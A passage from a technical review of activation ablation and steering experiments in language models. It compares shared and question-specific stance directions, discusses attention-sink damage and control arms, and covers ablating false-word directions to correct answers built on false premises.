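| Shared | Every token | Readout band | −0.03 to 0.15 |
| Random | Every token | Readout band | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Shared | First answer only | One layer | 0.16 to 0.88 |
| Random | First answer only | One layer | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The top row covers all 22 models, and the next three rows cover the 19 instruction-tuned ones. Armstrong reports the single-layer random ablation for six models.

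The near-zero result for the question's own direction only checks the code, because the identity in the worked example guarantees it whatever the local directions encode. The result for the shared direction, g, is not guaranteed, because g comes from other entities, and the ablation starts only after the remainders have had several layers to develop and leaves them in place. If the model stored each answer along an axis specific to the question, removing g would have left most of the coupling. Instead, most of the effect depends on one direction per layer, common to questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians.

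The local ablation edits one token in every layer, whereas the shared ablation edits every token, including those of the second question, in only some layers. Subtracting one result from the other therefore doesn't show that the local direction accounts for the last 15%. Armstrong does not include a condition that ablates local directions at the same tokens and layers where g was ablated.

According to the paper's abstract, ablating the shared direction leaves "at most 17%" of the effect, slightly more than the maximum of 0.15 over all pairs. The higher figure matches one from a breakdown by the model's confidence in its second answer. In Llama-3.1-70B, the ablation left 0.17 of the coupling among the 365 pairs where that confidence was below 90%. Averaged over models, it left 0.06 at every confidence level, while ablating the random direction left 0.99 to 1.00, so the result does not depend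 on answers that were almost certain. In the three base models, which have no random control, ablating the shared direction left −0.15 to 0.15.

Ablating the random direction left between 0.93 and 1.06 in 17 of the 19 models. The lowest value was 0.75, in Qwen2.5-0.5B. That model's values were 0.94 and 1.04 in the breakdown by confidence, which uses more pairs, so the low value probably reflects the particular sample or random draw.

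As in other studies, the random arm makes a smaller change than the fitted one. Under mean ablation, the average squared change on ordinary text is the variance of activations along u. Along g, this variance was 1.8 to 62.9 times the average for all directions, depending on the model, while along a random direction it was close to the average. The imbalance is probably greater at the answer token, where the Yes and No states differ along g. Armstrong has no control matched for the size of the change, so the random arm shows only that removing an arbitrary direction is not enough.

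Removing g from every token may reduce the coupling by disrupting how the model processes the second question. The single-layer ablations test this by editing only the first answer, which leaves the second question's tokens unedited. They still removed between 12% and 84% of the coupling, so some of the effect must pass through the component along g at the answer itself. Most of the remaining coupling had already reached later tokens by the edited layer.

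### The remainder was never ablated on its own

Armstrong does not ablate e_q, the question-specific part of a local direction, so the experiment does not directly test whether that part is necessary. The closest test adds directions to the No conversation at one layer. In instruction-tuned models, adding the whole difference d_q reproduced 0.13 to 0.87 of the coupling, adding only the shared part reproduced 0.08 to 0.81, and adding only e_q reproduced −0.03 to 0.16.

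In most models the shared part clearly has a larger effect. Gemma-2-27B is an exception, with 0.15 for the remainder and 0.12 for the shared part, although both figures varied a lot between the three groups of entities. The remainder may not be specific to a question, because g came from the other three domains, so anything common to all questions about activities also counts as remainder.

The effect of adding a vector also doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it. In Qwen3-32B, adding the whole difference reproduced only 0.13 of the coupling, yet ablating g alone at the same token and layer removed 0.31. A small effect from adding the remainder therefore doesn't establish what removing it would do.

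The band ablation gives indirect evidence. It removes g, leaves the remainder, and cuts the coupling to 0.15 or less, so the remainder cannot sustain much of the effect alone. The remainder could still matter in combination with g. A direct test would scale e_q to length one and ablate it at the answer token in both conversations, in every layer after the embedding. If nearly all of the coupling survived, the remainder would be unnecessary. If much of the coupling disappeared, and a random change of the same size reduced it less, that would be evidence that a local direction has a causal effect beyond that of the shared one.

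Couplings differ a great deal between pairs, and Armstrong traces much of the difference to the second question rather than to question-specific directions. Adding a fixed step along g to the No conversation moved some second questions towards Yes and others towards No. The size and sign of that response predicted a pair's coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.95). How far the first answer extended along g was a weak predictor (−0.14 to 0.29).

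The response also depends on training and context. The step moved the answer the opposite way for 0 to 21% of questions in the base models and for 14 to 49% in their instruction-tuned counterparts. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release built on one of those base models, it did so for 96%. When Armstrong told that model to be a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of pairs with positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. Ablating the same direction can therefore have opposite effects on two examples, so opposite effects alone are not evidence that each example has its own direction.

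Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the remainders hold relevant information. The cosine between the local directions of two questions predicted their coupling on test entities, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85. The correlations were still 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong accounted for similar wording and similar model states before the answer. If every difference were a positive multiple of g, all these cosines would equal 1 and could not predict coupling. These results support a claim about what local directions predict, but not about what removing them does.

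### Most of the damage comes from the first token

Ablating g at every token in the readout band raised perplexity on ordinary text by less than 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by 1,440% in Gemma-2-27B. That model also lost 23 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Armstrong then repeated the ablation but left the first token of the text unchanged.

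| Model | Perplexity rise, every token | Perplexity rise, first token spared | Single answers kept, every token | Single answers kept, first token spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1,440% | 10% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86% | 0.3% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% | 0.2% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44% | 1.3% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 0.3% | 30% | 91% |

An attention head, which moves information between tokens, distributes a fixed total of attention over the tokens it can see. A head with nothing useful to move still has to direct its attention somewhere, and in many models it goes to the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines such a token as one that receives a lot of attention despite holding little information. It reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*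 (2025) proposes that attending to the first token lets a head do almost nothing by default. For example, it describes a head in Gemma 7B that appears to become active only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

The sink depends on the state of the first token, which in many models contains a few extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four among about 40,000 values in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest around 10,000 times the median. They occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Zeroing those four raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while zeroing four values of median size did no harm. Setting the large values to their own averages also did no harm, which suggests that the model uses them as constants. In LLaMA3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) prevented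 the sink from forming by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token.

Armstrong's ablation also sets the component along g to an average, but one computed from ordinary tokens, excluding the first token. At the first token it therefore replaces an unusual value with a typical one, which makes it more like the damaging intervention by Sun and colleagues than the harmless one. In Gemma-2-27B, the replacement moves the first token about 27 standard deviations along g, measured by the spread of ordinary tokens. A reference value specific to the first token would probably avoid the damage, since that token's state hardly varies.

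Sparing the first token from ablation cannot preserve any information about the stance. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token that precedes the answer has the same state in the Yes and No conversations. With the first token spared, ablating g still left only −0.03 to 0.14 of the coupling, while the rise in perplexity fell to at most 1.3% in 18 models. In Gemma-2-27B, the remaining coupling was 0.00 whether or not the first token was spared. This is better evidence against general damage than the random arm provides, because sparing the first token removed most of the damage without changing the effect on stance.

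Armstrong reports no perplexity for the random arm, so it is unclear how much general disturbance that control caused, though it was probably little. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which used steering rather than ablation, found that random vectors left perplexity near its baseline. Fitted vectors raised perplexity to between 13 and 401 at the greatest strength listed, compared with 5 to 8 at the lowest strength.

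Other ways of limiting the damage worked less well. Armstrong tried ablating fewer layers and removing only half or three-quarters of the component, then chose the least damaging setting that left at most 20% of the coupling. Perplexity still rose by 55% in Qwen3-32B and almost fourfold in Gemma-2-27B. Exempting from ablation every token whose activation was more than ten times the median length left Gemma-2-27B at 2.6 times its normal perplexity. One likely reason is that its first token's activation averages only about ten times the typical length, so it falls below the cut-off in some layers.

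Models also differ in how much they depend on these large values. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing experiment on a wider range of models and found no clear way to predict which ones it would damage. Perplexity on one set of texts rose from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. Yet Armstrong's ablation at every token slightly lowered perplexity in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so a model can depend heavily on the state of its first token and still work when one direction is removed there.

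### Overlap with the leading component of ordinary text

Armstrong looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model's perplexity rises when the ablation includes the first token. The length of the first token's activation and the distance the ablation moves it were both unrelated to the rise (rank correlations of 0.06 and 0.01). The variance of ordinary text along g did better, with a correlation of 0.56. The overlap between g and the first principal component of ordinary text, measured as a squared cosine, had the highest correlation of the four, the 0.73 already mentioned.

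The overlap is small even in the three models with the largest rises, with a squared cosine of 0.024 in Gemma-2-27B, 0.014 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.008 in Qwen3-32B. The average for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.0002. A researcher who treats a cosine of 0.15 as negligible could therefore miss the overlap that accompanies the worst damage.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, give a reason to expect some such relationship. If an intervention changes h to x, they estimate its side effects as

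(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text

In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering that scored higher on this measure gave lower accuracy on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. For an ablation, the formula becomes

(h·u − v)² × (average of (h·u)² over ordinary text)

The first factor is the squared removed length, and the second is how far ordinary activations extend along u. Both are often larger for a fitted direction than for a random one. Matching the removed length corrects only the first, so a size-matched random control may still disturb the model less than the fitted direction does.

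The correlation with the first principal component does not explain how the damage happens. Armstrong excluded the first token when computing that component, but most of the damage comes from editing the first token. The geometry of ordinary tokens therefore predicts harm at a token that did not contribute to it, and the paper does not identify what links the two. The evidence also comes from only 19 models, many of them related, and the large rises are concentrated in a few. Armstrong never ablates the first component itself, so the experiment does not test a PCA direction as an ablation control.

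Leaving out the first token matters for any study that computes this component. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the first component accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 with the first token included and 4% without it. A PCA control computed with that token may do little more than ablate the sink. Excluding the token doesn't always help, though. In Pythia-160M, the share fell only from 92% to 88%.

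High variance alone does not make a direction important, either. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes importance as variance multiplied by sensitivity, which is how strongly the model's output responds to a change along the direction. In GPT-2, two of 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after the third block, yet keeping only those two ruined the model's predictions. Ablating a direction that overlaps with a leading component may therefore do general damage, but that damage still has to be measured.

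### Low perplexity can hide changed answers

Armstrong also asked each question on its own, with no earlier answer to carry over. An ablation that removed only the influence of the first answer would not change these answers. When the ablation skipped the first token, 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B kept 66% and Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%.

In the abstract, Armstrong highlights the two Qwen3 models, whose answers moved by an average of 10.8 and 8.6 log-odds, close to their typical starting confidence of 13.0 and 8.8. Perplexity rose by only 1.3% and 0.3%, so someone who checked only perplexity would have judged the ablation harmless. Even when an answer stayed the same, its log-odds changed by an average of 0.2 to 5.6, depending on the model. Armstrong concludes that g carries part of the model's general disposition to answer yes or no.

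How much this complicates the interpretation of the lost coupling depends on how the answers moved. If the ablation adds the same amount to the log-odds of every answer, the change cancels when Armstrong subtracts the No conversation from the Yes conversation, and the coupling is unaffected. If it instead pulls all answers towards the same value, it would shrink every difference between them, including the coupling, without specifically targeting the first answer's influence. Armstrong reports how far the single answers moved but not whether they moved closer together. Plotting each answer's log-odds after the ablation against its value before would distinguish the two cases. A slope near 1 would indicate a common shift, and a slope near 0 would indicate that the model had lost much of its ability to tell yes from no.

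## How far one example's direction resembles the mean

If ablating local directions weakens the stance more than ablating the global mean direction at the same tokens and layers, there are two possible explanations. The model may encode the stance differently for each example, using one axis to separate yes from no about chess and another for tomatoes. Or it may use the same axis for both, and ablating the local direction may have a larger effect because that direction also carries the topic and wording of its example.

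To compare the readings, split the difference vector of pair i into two parts:

d_i = s_i + t_i

Here s_i represents the stance, and t_i is everything else that differs between the Yes and No versions. On the first reading, s_i points in a different direction for each example, so averaging blurs it. On the second, s_i points the same way for every example, averaging isolates it, and the local arm's advantage comes from t_i. Only the first reading supports the claim that the model has a stance direction specific to each example.

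Both versions of a pair share a topic, so subtraction cancels most of it. However, t_i still contains the answer word and anything the model computes by combining the answer with the topic.

### From agreement to the expected gap

A common measure of agreement is A, the average cosine similarity between the local directions of different examples. It also determines how closely a typical local direction resembles the mean. If g is the average of n local directions, rescaled to length one, then

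average of u_i·g = √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)A)

With hundreds of examples this is close to √A. Ablating g removes a fraction (u_i·g)² of pair i's squared difference, and this fraction averages at least about A. In the four-dimensional example, the two local directions have a cosine of 9/25 = 0.36, and ablating the mean direction of very many such pairs removed 9 of the 25 units.

| Average cosine between local directions (A) | Average cosine with the mean | Share of squared difference the mean removes, if all pairs agree equally |
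|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 5% |

The local direction removes 100% in every row, so the table shows how much the two arms differ in what they remove, but it doesn't measure how much their effects on behaviour differ. Low agreement is consistent with both readings, and distinguishing them requires further controls.

### Agreement within a question and between questions

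*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement for 20 behaviours in three models. Rank-1 steering adds a single fixed vector. Two of the behaviours, sycophancy and hedging, are close to a stance, while many others are styles, such as using nautical vocabulary. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 5 pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. Combining every instruction pair with every question gave 500 difference vectors per layer, measured at the last prompt token.

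Robertson and colleagues split the agreement between these vectors into two terms:

A = w·A_same + (1 − w)·A_diff

A_same is the average cosine between vectors that share a question but come from different instruction pairs. A_diff is the average for vectors from different questions. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs share a question, so w is about 0.008 and A is almost identical to A_diff. The ratio A_same/A is called the granularity of a behaviour. A ratio well above 1 means that different instruction pairs give similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next.

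| Model | Lowest granularity | Highest granularity | Sycophancy | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.23 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

For sycophancy and hedging, vectors from the same question agree barely more than vectors from different questions, and sometimes less. Ratios below 1 probably reflect the wording of the instructions. A fifth of the vector pairs from different questions share an instruction pair, whereas none of the pairs from the same question do. If wording affects the direction, this overlap raises A_diff and hides some of the variation between questions. The ratio also doesn't measure the level of agreement, since it equals 1 whether both terms are 0.9 or 0.1.

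In a second analysis, Robertson and colleagues averaged activations over the model's whole response and split the variation of the vectors around their mean. The question accounted for 42% of this variation, the instruction pair for 16%, and the specific combination of the two for the other 42%. The variation itself makes up about 1 − A of the vectors' squared length, so the question would account for about 8% of the squared length if A were 0.8, and about 34% if A were 0.2. Some of the question's 42% is noise, because each question's average rests on only five vectors. Judging by the size of the combination term, noise contributes about 10 of the 42 points.

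By this second measure, sycophancy is one of the more question-dependent behaviours, although its granularity is near 1. This dependence may arise because an activation averaged over a response reflects its wording, which varies with the question. That would fit the second reading, in which the local direction carries topic and wording.

Robertson and colleagues lean towards the first reading and describe the question's share as the concept genuinely taking different forms in different contexts. One of their tests gives some support to the second. For eight behaviours in Gemma 3 27B, they found the axis along which the questions' average directions differ most, and steered with it. Its cosine with the ordinary steering vector was 0.04 to 0.12. The text stayed coherent, but the behaviour did not appear, and the score fell by an average of 18.8 points out of 100. The test isn't decisive, because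 it applied one axis to every question, and a question-specific stance direction might work only on its own question.

When the direction varies from question to question, the average may not closely match the direction for any of them. Across the 60 combinations of behaviour and model, those with higher granularity tended to have lower best steering scores (rank correlation −0.46). Yet the most granular behaviour in Gemma 3 27B, constantly citing books and other media, still reached 87.6 out of 100. The local and global arms may therefore differ much less in behaviour than the low agreement between their directions suggests.

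A gap can also come from a poorly estimated mean. In Gemma 3 27B, a few difference vectors for the behaviour of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer were about ten times as long as the rest, so they dominated the average. Scaling every vector to length one before averaging raised the best score by 6.5 points. A local direction could outperform a distorted mean even if neither reading were true.

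### Different directions can work equally well

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why adding a mean difference vector works for some behaviours and fails for others. The thesis used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Braun measured the cosine between each example's difference vector and the mean of those vectors, which was the steering vector. Higher cosines predicted more reliable steering. Steering was also more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering vector. Braun and four coauthors reported the same link between cosine and reliability in a related 2025 paper. Robertson and colleagues point out that this paper used a fixed layer and mostly multiple-choice questions.

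If this pattern holds for ablation, the gap between the local and global arms should be largest for stances with low agreement. A study that pools several stances should report the agreement for each, because one or two stances with poorly matched vectors could produce most of the average gap.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed similarly, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This favours the second reading, because wording evidently changes the direction with little effect on the behaviour. A low cosine between a local direction and the mean is therefore not enough to predict that their effects will differ.

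The four-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The local directions of its two pairs are (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding c times either vector raises the shared stance coordinate by 0.6c, so the two are equally good for steering if only that coordinate matters. But ablating pair 1's own direction reduces its stance difference from 3 to 0, while ablating pair 2's direction only reduces it to 1.92. We therefore can't infer from Braun's result whether two directions would be interchangeable in an ablation study.

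### The best direction for each context

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) report much less agreement than one might expect from the granularity figures, but they measured a different kind of direction. For 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they calculated which small change to an activation would best promote the concept in the model's next word, rather than subtracting the activations of a contrast pair.

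Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the activation on the model's logits, the scores it turns into word probabilities p. Let r be a vector with 1 for each token that expresses the concept and 0 for the others. The locally optimal direction is

v*(h) ∝ (JᵀFJ + μI)⁻¹ JᵀFr, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

and μ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The term JᵀFr points towards activations that give the concept's tokens more probability. The inverse then reduces the weight of directions to which the output as a whole is sensitive, which favours changes that affect the concept and little else.

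In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. They became more similar in later layers, but their average cosine stayed below 0.2 in most of the models. Shafran and Geva also tested the best direction from one context in another. Its alignment with the concept was less than 10% of that of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

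At face value, these results favour the first reading and predict a large gap between the arms, especially in early layers. However, v* describes what the model would respond to, while a local direction describes how two of its states differ. The comparison also favours the local direction because v* is by definition the best direction for its own context. In addition, a direction borrowed from one other context is a weaker alternative than a mean over many. If the cosines between contexts were all 0.2, the average of many such directions would have a cosine of about 0.45 with each of them.

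Shafran and Geva also steered with ordinary mean difference vectors and found that the same vector could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another, much as Armstrong's fixed step along g did with Yes and No. An average over items can therefore understate how strongly the global direction affects each one, because effects with opposite signs cancel. A study should compare the arms item by item so that cancellation in the global arm does not create an apparent gap.

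### Several directions for one concept

If examples fall into a few groups, a small set of directions might have most of the effect of individual local directions. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the outputs of individual attention heads. At each selected head, they sorted the positive activations into two to six clusters and the negative activations into the same number. They then paired the clusters so that the directions from negative to positive agreed as closely as possible. For each input, one version of the method adds the direction closest to the input's own activation.

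In their main test, Wang and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and scored each model by multiplying its share of truthful answers by its share of informative ones. Averaged over six models, the score was 0.60 without steering, 0.66 with a single mean direction per head and 0.75 with a direction chosen for each input. They report that the single mean improved each model's score by 16.2% on average, and their method by 34.2%. The single mean did better than their method in two models, scoring 0.810 against 0.798 in Mistral 7B and 0.770 against 0.749 in Gemma 2 9B.

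Much of the gain in Llama 2 7B came from fewer refusals such as "I have no comment", which count as truthful but uninformative. Refusals made up 31% of its answers with the single mean and 8% with the chosen directions. The single mean thus changed the model's behaviour, but often by making it refuse. A gap between local and global directions can reflect side effects like this as well as a failure to produce the intended stance.

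Wang and colleagues also steered Llama 3 8B to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, a task closer to changing a stance. The success rate was 12% without steering, 37% with the single mean per head and 51% with the chosen direction. But a single mean added to the residual stream at one layer reached 46%, and the results varied by 5 to 8 points between test splits. Where a study applies the mean can therefore matter about as much as whether it uses one direction or several.

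When Wang and colleagues let each input combine its nearest positive and negative clusters instead of keeping the clusters in fixed pairs, the TruthfulQA score fell in all six models, by an average of 0.033. The method gained from a few directions that agreed with one another, and it lost some of that gain when the choice became more local. If stance directions behave the same way, averages within groups of similar examples could close much of the gap between the local and global arms.

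### A working direction from a single trace

Vitenko (2026) found in *VERS* that one example can supply almost the same direction as many. The goal was to stop Qwen3-1.7B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, from rechecking its work unnecessarily. Vitenko trained two further models, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from its description.

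Vitenko found 35 places in a single written solution where the model was about to express doubt, for example with "Wait". The last paragraph of each place's activation description predicted what would come next, and Vitenko replaced it with a fixed prediction that the solution would continue. The difference between the activations rebuilt from the new and old descriptions gave one vector per place. Vitenko scaled each vector to length one and averaged them. Adding this average at paragraph breaks shortened the model's output by 45.8% on 1,319 school mathematics problems, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points.

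Directions built from more solutions, or from other places in them, had cosines of 0.93 to 0.999 with one another. On 120 test questions, the average output was 2,158 tokens without steering, 1,283 with the direction from one solution, and 1,240 to 1,344 with the others. If stance directions were this similar, ablating the mean direction would remove about 90% of a typical pair's difference, so the local arm could do only slightly better.

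However, Vitenko's method makes agreement likely because every vector comes from inserting the same text, so the vectors share wording as well as meaning. When Vitenko paraphrased the inserted text in five ways, the average cosine between the resulting directions dropped to 0.754. Changing the wording changed the direction more than changing the solution did, which again fits the second reading. A study that uses the same answer word in all its pairs could overestimate agreement for the same reason.

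The direction also averages 35 differences, so it isn't a local direction in the sense used here. Vitenko tested single differences too, adding each once at its own place in the text, at a quarter of the usual strength. Where a paragraph originally began with "Wait", the model went on to express doubt 96.5% of the time without steering, 94.1% with a random vector of the same length and 74.2% with the single difference. One example's vector can therefore have an effect, but Vitenko did not add the averaged direction in the same test, so the result doesn't measure the gap between local and global directions.

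### From adding directions to removing them

The cosines between difference vectors and the share of the difference that the mean would remove also apply to ablation, because neither depends on whether a direction is later added or removed. The sizes of the steering effects don't carry over directly, because in ablation the activation itself determines the size of the change.

This matters for methods that choose a direction to suit the input. Wang and colleagues selected the direction closest to the current activation, and in steering they could set its strength separately. But ablating that direction would remove more of the activation than ablating one at a wider angle, and that alone could make the effect larger.

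Ablation also makes it easier for topic to influence the result. Ablating u_i to zero removes both the difference between the two versions and m·u_i, the component of their shared midpoint along the local direction. The midpoint contains the topic information that subtraction cancelled from d_i. If u_i overlaps with that information, local ablation could weaken the model's representation of the question as being about chess. Ablating the global direction would probably have less of this effect because it averages over many topics.

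In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that directions adapted to each input generally outperformed a single mean direction, both when added (steering) and when projected out (ablation). This advantage could come from a stance that varies between inputs or from other content in the adapted directions.

A single direction that works for steering may also fail for ablation. If a model can express a stance along several directions, adding any one of them may be enough to produce it, but removing one leaves the others in place. The success of Vitenko's direction therefore doesn't guarantee that ablating a global mean would remove a stance. If the stance survived, the model might encode it differently for each example, or every example might use the same few directions and the mean might capture only one of them.

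## Directions chosen separately for each prompt

A local direction contains everything that differs between the two versions of a pair, so it mixes the stance with topic and wording. One way to avoid this is to give each prompt the direction of a single word. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, did this with Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained from scratch on Italian and English. Each of their prompts contains a falsehood, and they ablated the direction of that prompt's false word. The behaviour they studied is close to a stance, since the model either goes along with the user's false claim or corrects it.

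### How a word gets its direction

To score a token t as the next word, a model takes the dot product of its final activation (after rescaling) with a vector w_t that belongs to that token. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, extends this to earlier layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how it replaces all the layers after a given one with a linear approximation. This is a matrix J that gives the effect of a small change at that layer on the final activation, averaged over many prompts and token positions. A small change δ shifts the final activation by about Jδ, and so shifts the token's score by w_t·Jδ = (Jᵀw_t)·δ. The token's direction is therefore

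v_t = Jᵀw_t / ‖Jᵀw_t‖

A small push along v_t raises token t's score faster than an equal push in any other direction. Davide and Collovà estimated J from 100 passages of Italian Wikipedia, so at a given layer "Venice" has the same direction in every prompt. The prompt determines only which word's direction they ablate.

### Four arms on 25 prompts

Davide and Collovà took 25 facts and put a false version of each into five framings. One framing presupposes the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Others state it openly, for example by attributing it to an invented source. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly, and 18 of these errors were in the presupposed framing. In 25 of the 29, the lens ranked the true word among its top ten candidates somewhere in layers 19 to 29 of the model's 32. Davide and Collovà call the truth "suppressed" in these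 25 cases and used those prompts for the ablation.

In each arm, they projected one direction out of every token's activations at all eleven layers and had the model answer again. The model always chose the most probable next token, so sampling could not change the answer.

| Direction ablated | Corrected | Partly corrected | No better or worse | Worse | Texts that changed at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
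| False token | 11 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| Random vector | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 (automatic check) | – | – | – | 3 |
| True token | 0 (automatic check) | – | – | – | 12 |

One of the corrected prompts asks which city the Leaning Tower of Venice is in. In the three cases that got worse, the model had previously given a wrong but informative answer and now gave none. Two of these were the question about London and one about how many people speak Spanish, "official language of Brazil". In both, the false word is also the subject of the question, which may be why removing it made the response worse.

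Two people independently labelled the outputs of the false-token and random arms, in mixed order and without knowing which arm each came from. In the false-token arm, one initially counted 13 corrections and the other 11, and they agreed on 84% of the prompts. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.68. They then settled their disagreements using written rules. For the other two arms, Davide and Collovà relied on an automatic search for the true word. This search accepts answers that name the right entity but are still false, and it can also miss paraphrases.

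An exact McNemar test compared the two labelled arms, using only the prompts where their results differed. The false-token arm did better on all 11 of these prompts. If each arm were equally likely to do better on each prompt, a split this uneven in either direction would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.001.

### Why another word is a stronger control than a random vector

Ablating the random vector removes only about 0.02% of an activation's squared length on average, and the vector isn't the direction of any word. Its failure therefore doesn't rule out that removing any word's direction this close to the output would weaken the false answer enough for the model to give the true one.

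The unrelated-token and true-token arms use the same formula, matrix J and layers as the false-token arm, and differ from it only in the word. If all word directions had the same effect, these arms should have produced corrections too.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3.6-27B and in two smaller models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. On questions that each model had answered correctly, ablating the direction for an unrelated word left every answer correct in all three models. Ablating the direction for the concept that the question was about left 61% to 72% of answers correct, and ablating the direction for the answer word left 53%, 19% and 0% correct.

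However, ablating two directions built in the same way can still remove components of different lengths. The activation probably has only a small component along an unrelated word's direction, so ablating that direction removes little. In Minerva, ablating the unrelated word's direction changed only 3 texts, fewer than ablating the random vector did, although Davide and Collovà used just one random draw.

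The true word is better matched in this respect, because Davide and Collovà selected prompts where the lens ranked it highly. Ablating it changed 12 texts. They call this comparable to the 22 in the false-token arm, and argue that it rules out a larger disturbance as the explanation. But 12 is only about half of 22, and this arm also removes the word that would count as a correction. In their own test on 116 prompts that the model answered correctly, ablating the true word's direction removed the word from 99 answers, compared with 3 for a random vector. One answer became "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". The true-token arm was therefore unlikely to produce a correction, whatever the size of the disturbance. Counting how often it made the model drop the falsehood would be more informative.

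A third word of the same kind would make a better control. When a user attributes the Mona Lisa to Caravaggio, the lens shows other painters among its candidates in early layers. If one of them were still prominent in the ablated layers, a researcher could remove that painter's direction instead. The disturbance would be more similar in kind, and perhaps in size. The model could also still answer "Leonardo".

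Even with that control, the corrections might only mean that the model names Pisa when it can't easily write "Venice". Davide and Collovà repeated the experiment with w_t as the direction, without the matrix J. By the automatic check, this restored the true word in 12 prompts, compared with 13 for the lens direction, and 9 of the new texts were identical. Because w_t is defined entirely by how the model scores an output word, this result suggests that the ablation works mainly by blocking a word rather than by removing a disposition to accept what the user says.

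Davide and Collovà also tried a general direction, taken from a probe trained to distinguish true from false premises on 640 prompts about other facts. Ablating it restored none of the 25 answers and changed only 3 texts. This is weak evidence that prompt-specific directions work better than shared ones, because the probe's accuracy was 77% at layer 10 but only about 61% in the ablated layers. Classification accuracy is also a poor predictor of an ablation's effect. In *Centered Ablation*, the most discriminative direction tested was the least effective one to ablate. A mean difference between false and true premises would have been a fairer comparison.

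### What 25 selected prompts can support

The 25 prompts concern only 20 facts. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, warns that treating related observations as independent can make a result look more certain than it is. Four of the prompts are based on the false claim that the liver, rather than the kidneys, filters the blood, and the ablation corrected all four, so the 11 corrections cover only eight facts. Counting facts instead of prompts gives a split of 8 to 0, with a probability of about 0.008, so the difference from the random arm is still hard to attribute to chance.

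The evidence is weaker for framings other than the presupposed one. Seven of the 25 prompts used other framings, and the ablation corrected only three of them, all about the liver.

Selection also affects the result because all 25 answers were wrong to begin with, so any change could only correct them or leave them wrong. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a similar case in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, and the initially quiet ones then appear to become more active. The random arm helps because it used the same 25 prompts and corrected none. Still, a control that corrects 11% of such prompts on average would correct none of 25 about one time in twenty.

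The 44% correction rate applies only to prompts where the model was wrong and the lens could find the true word. It doesn't cover questions whose answer the model doesn't know. Davide and Collovà also didn't ablate the false word on the 96 prompts that included a falsehood and that the model had answered correctly, so we don't know how often the same intervention would make a correct answer wrong.

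### Three controls for a local stance direction

A study of stance needs the equivalent of "another word": a direction built like the local one but with different content. Shuffled labels, which *How Far Can You Steer?* used as a control, can't provide it. With a single pair, swapping the labels only turns u into −u, and since (h·u)u is the same for both, the ablation doesn't change at all. There are three other options:

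- **A difference from another example.** The researcher computes the Yes-minus-No difference for tomatoes and ablates it in the chess conversation. It tests whether any single difference between Yes and No would do. Unlike the global mean, it is also as noisy as the local direction, because both come from just one pair.
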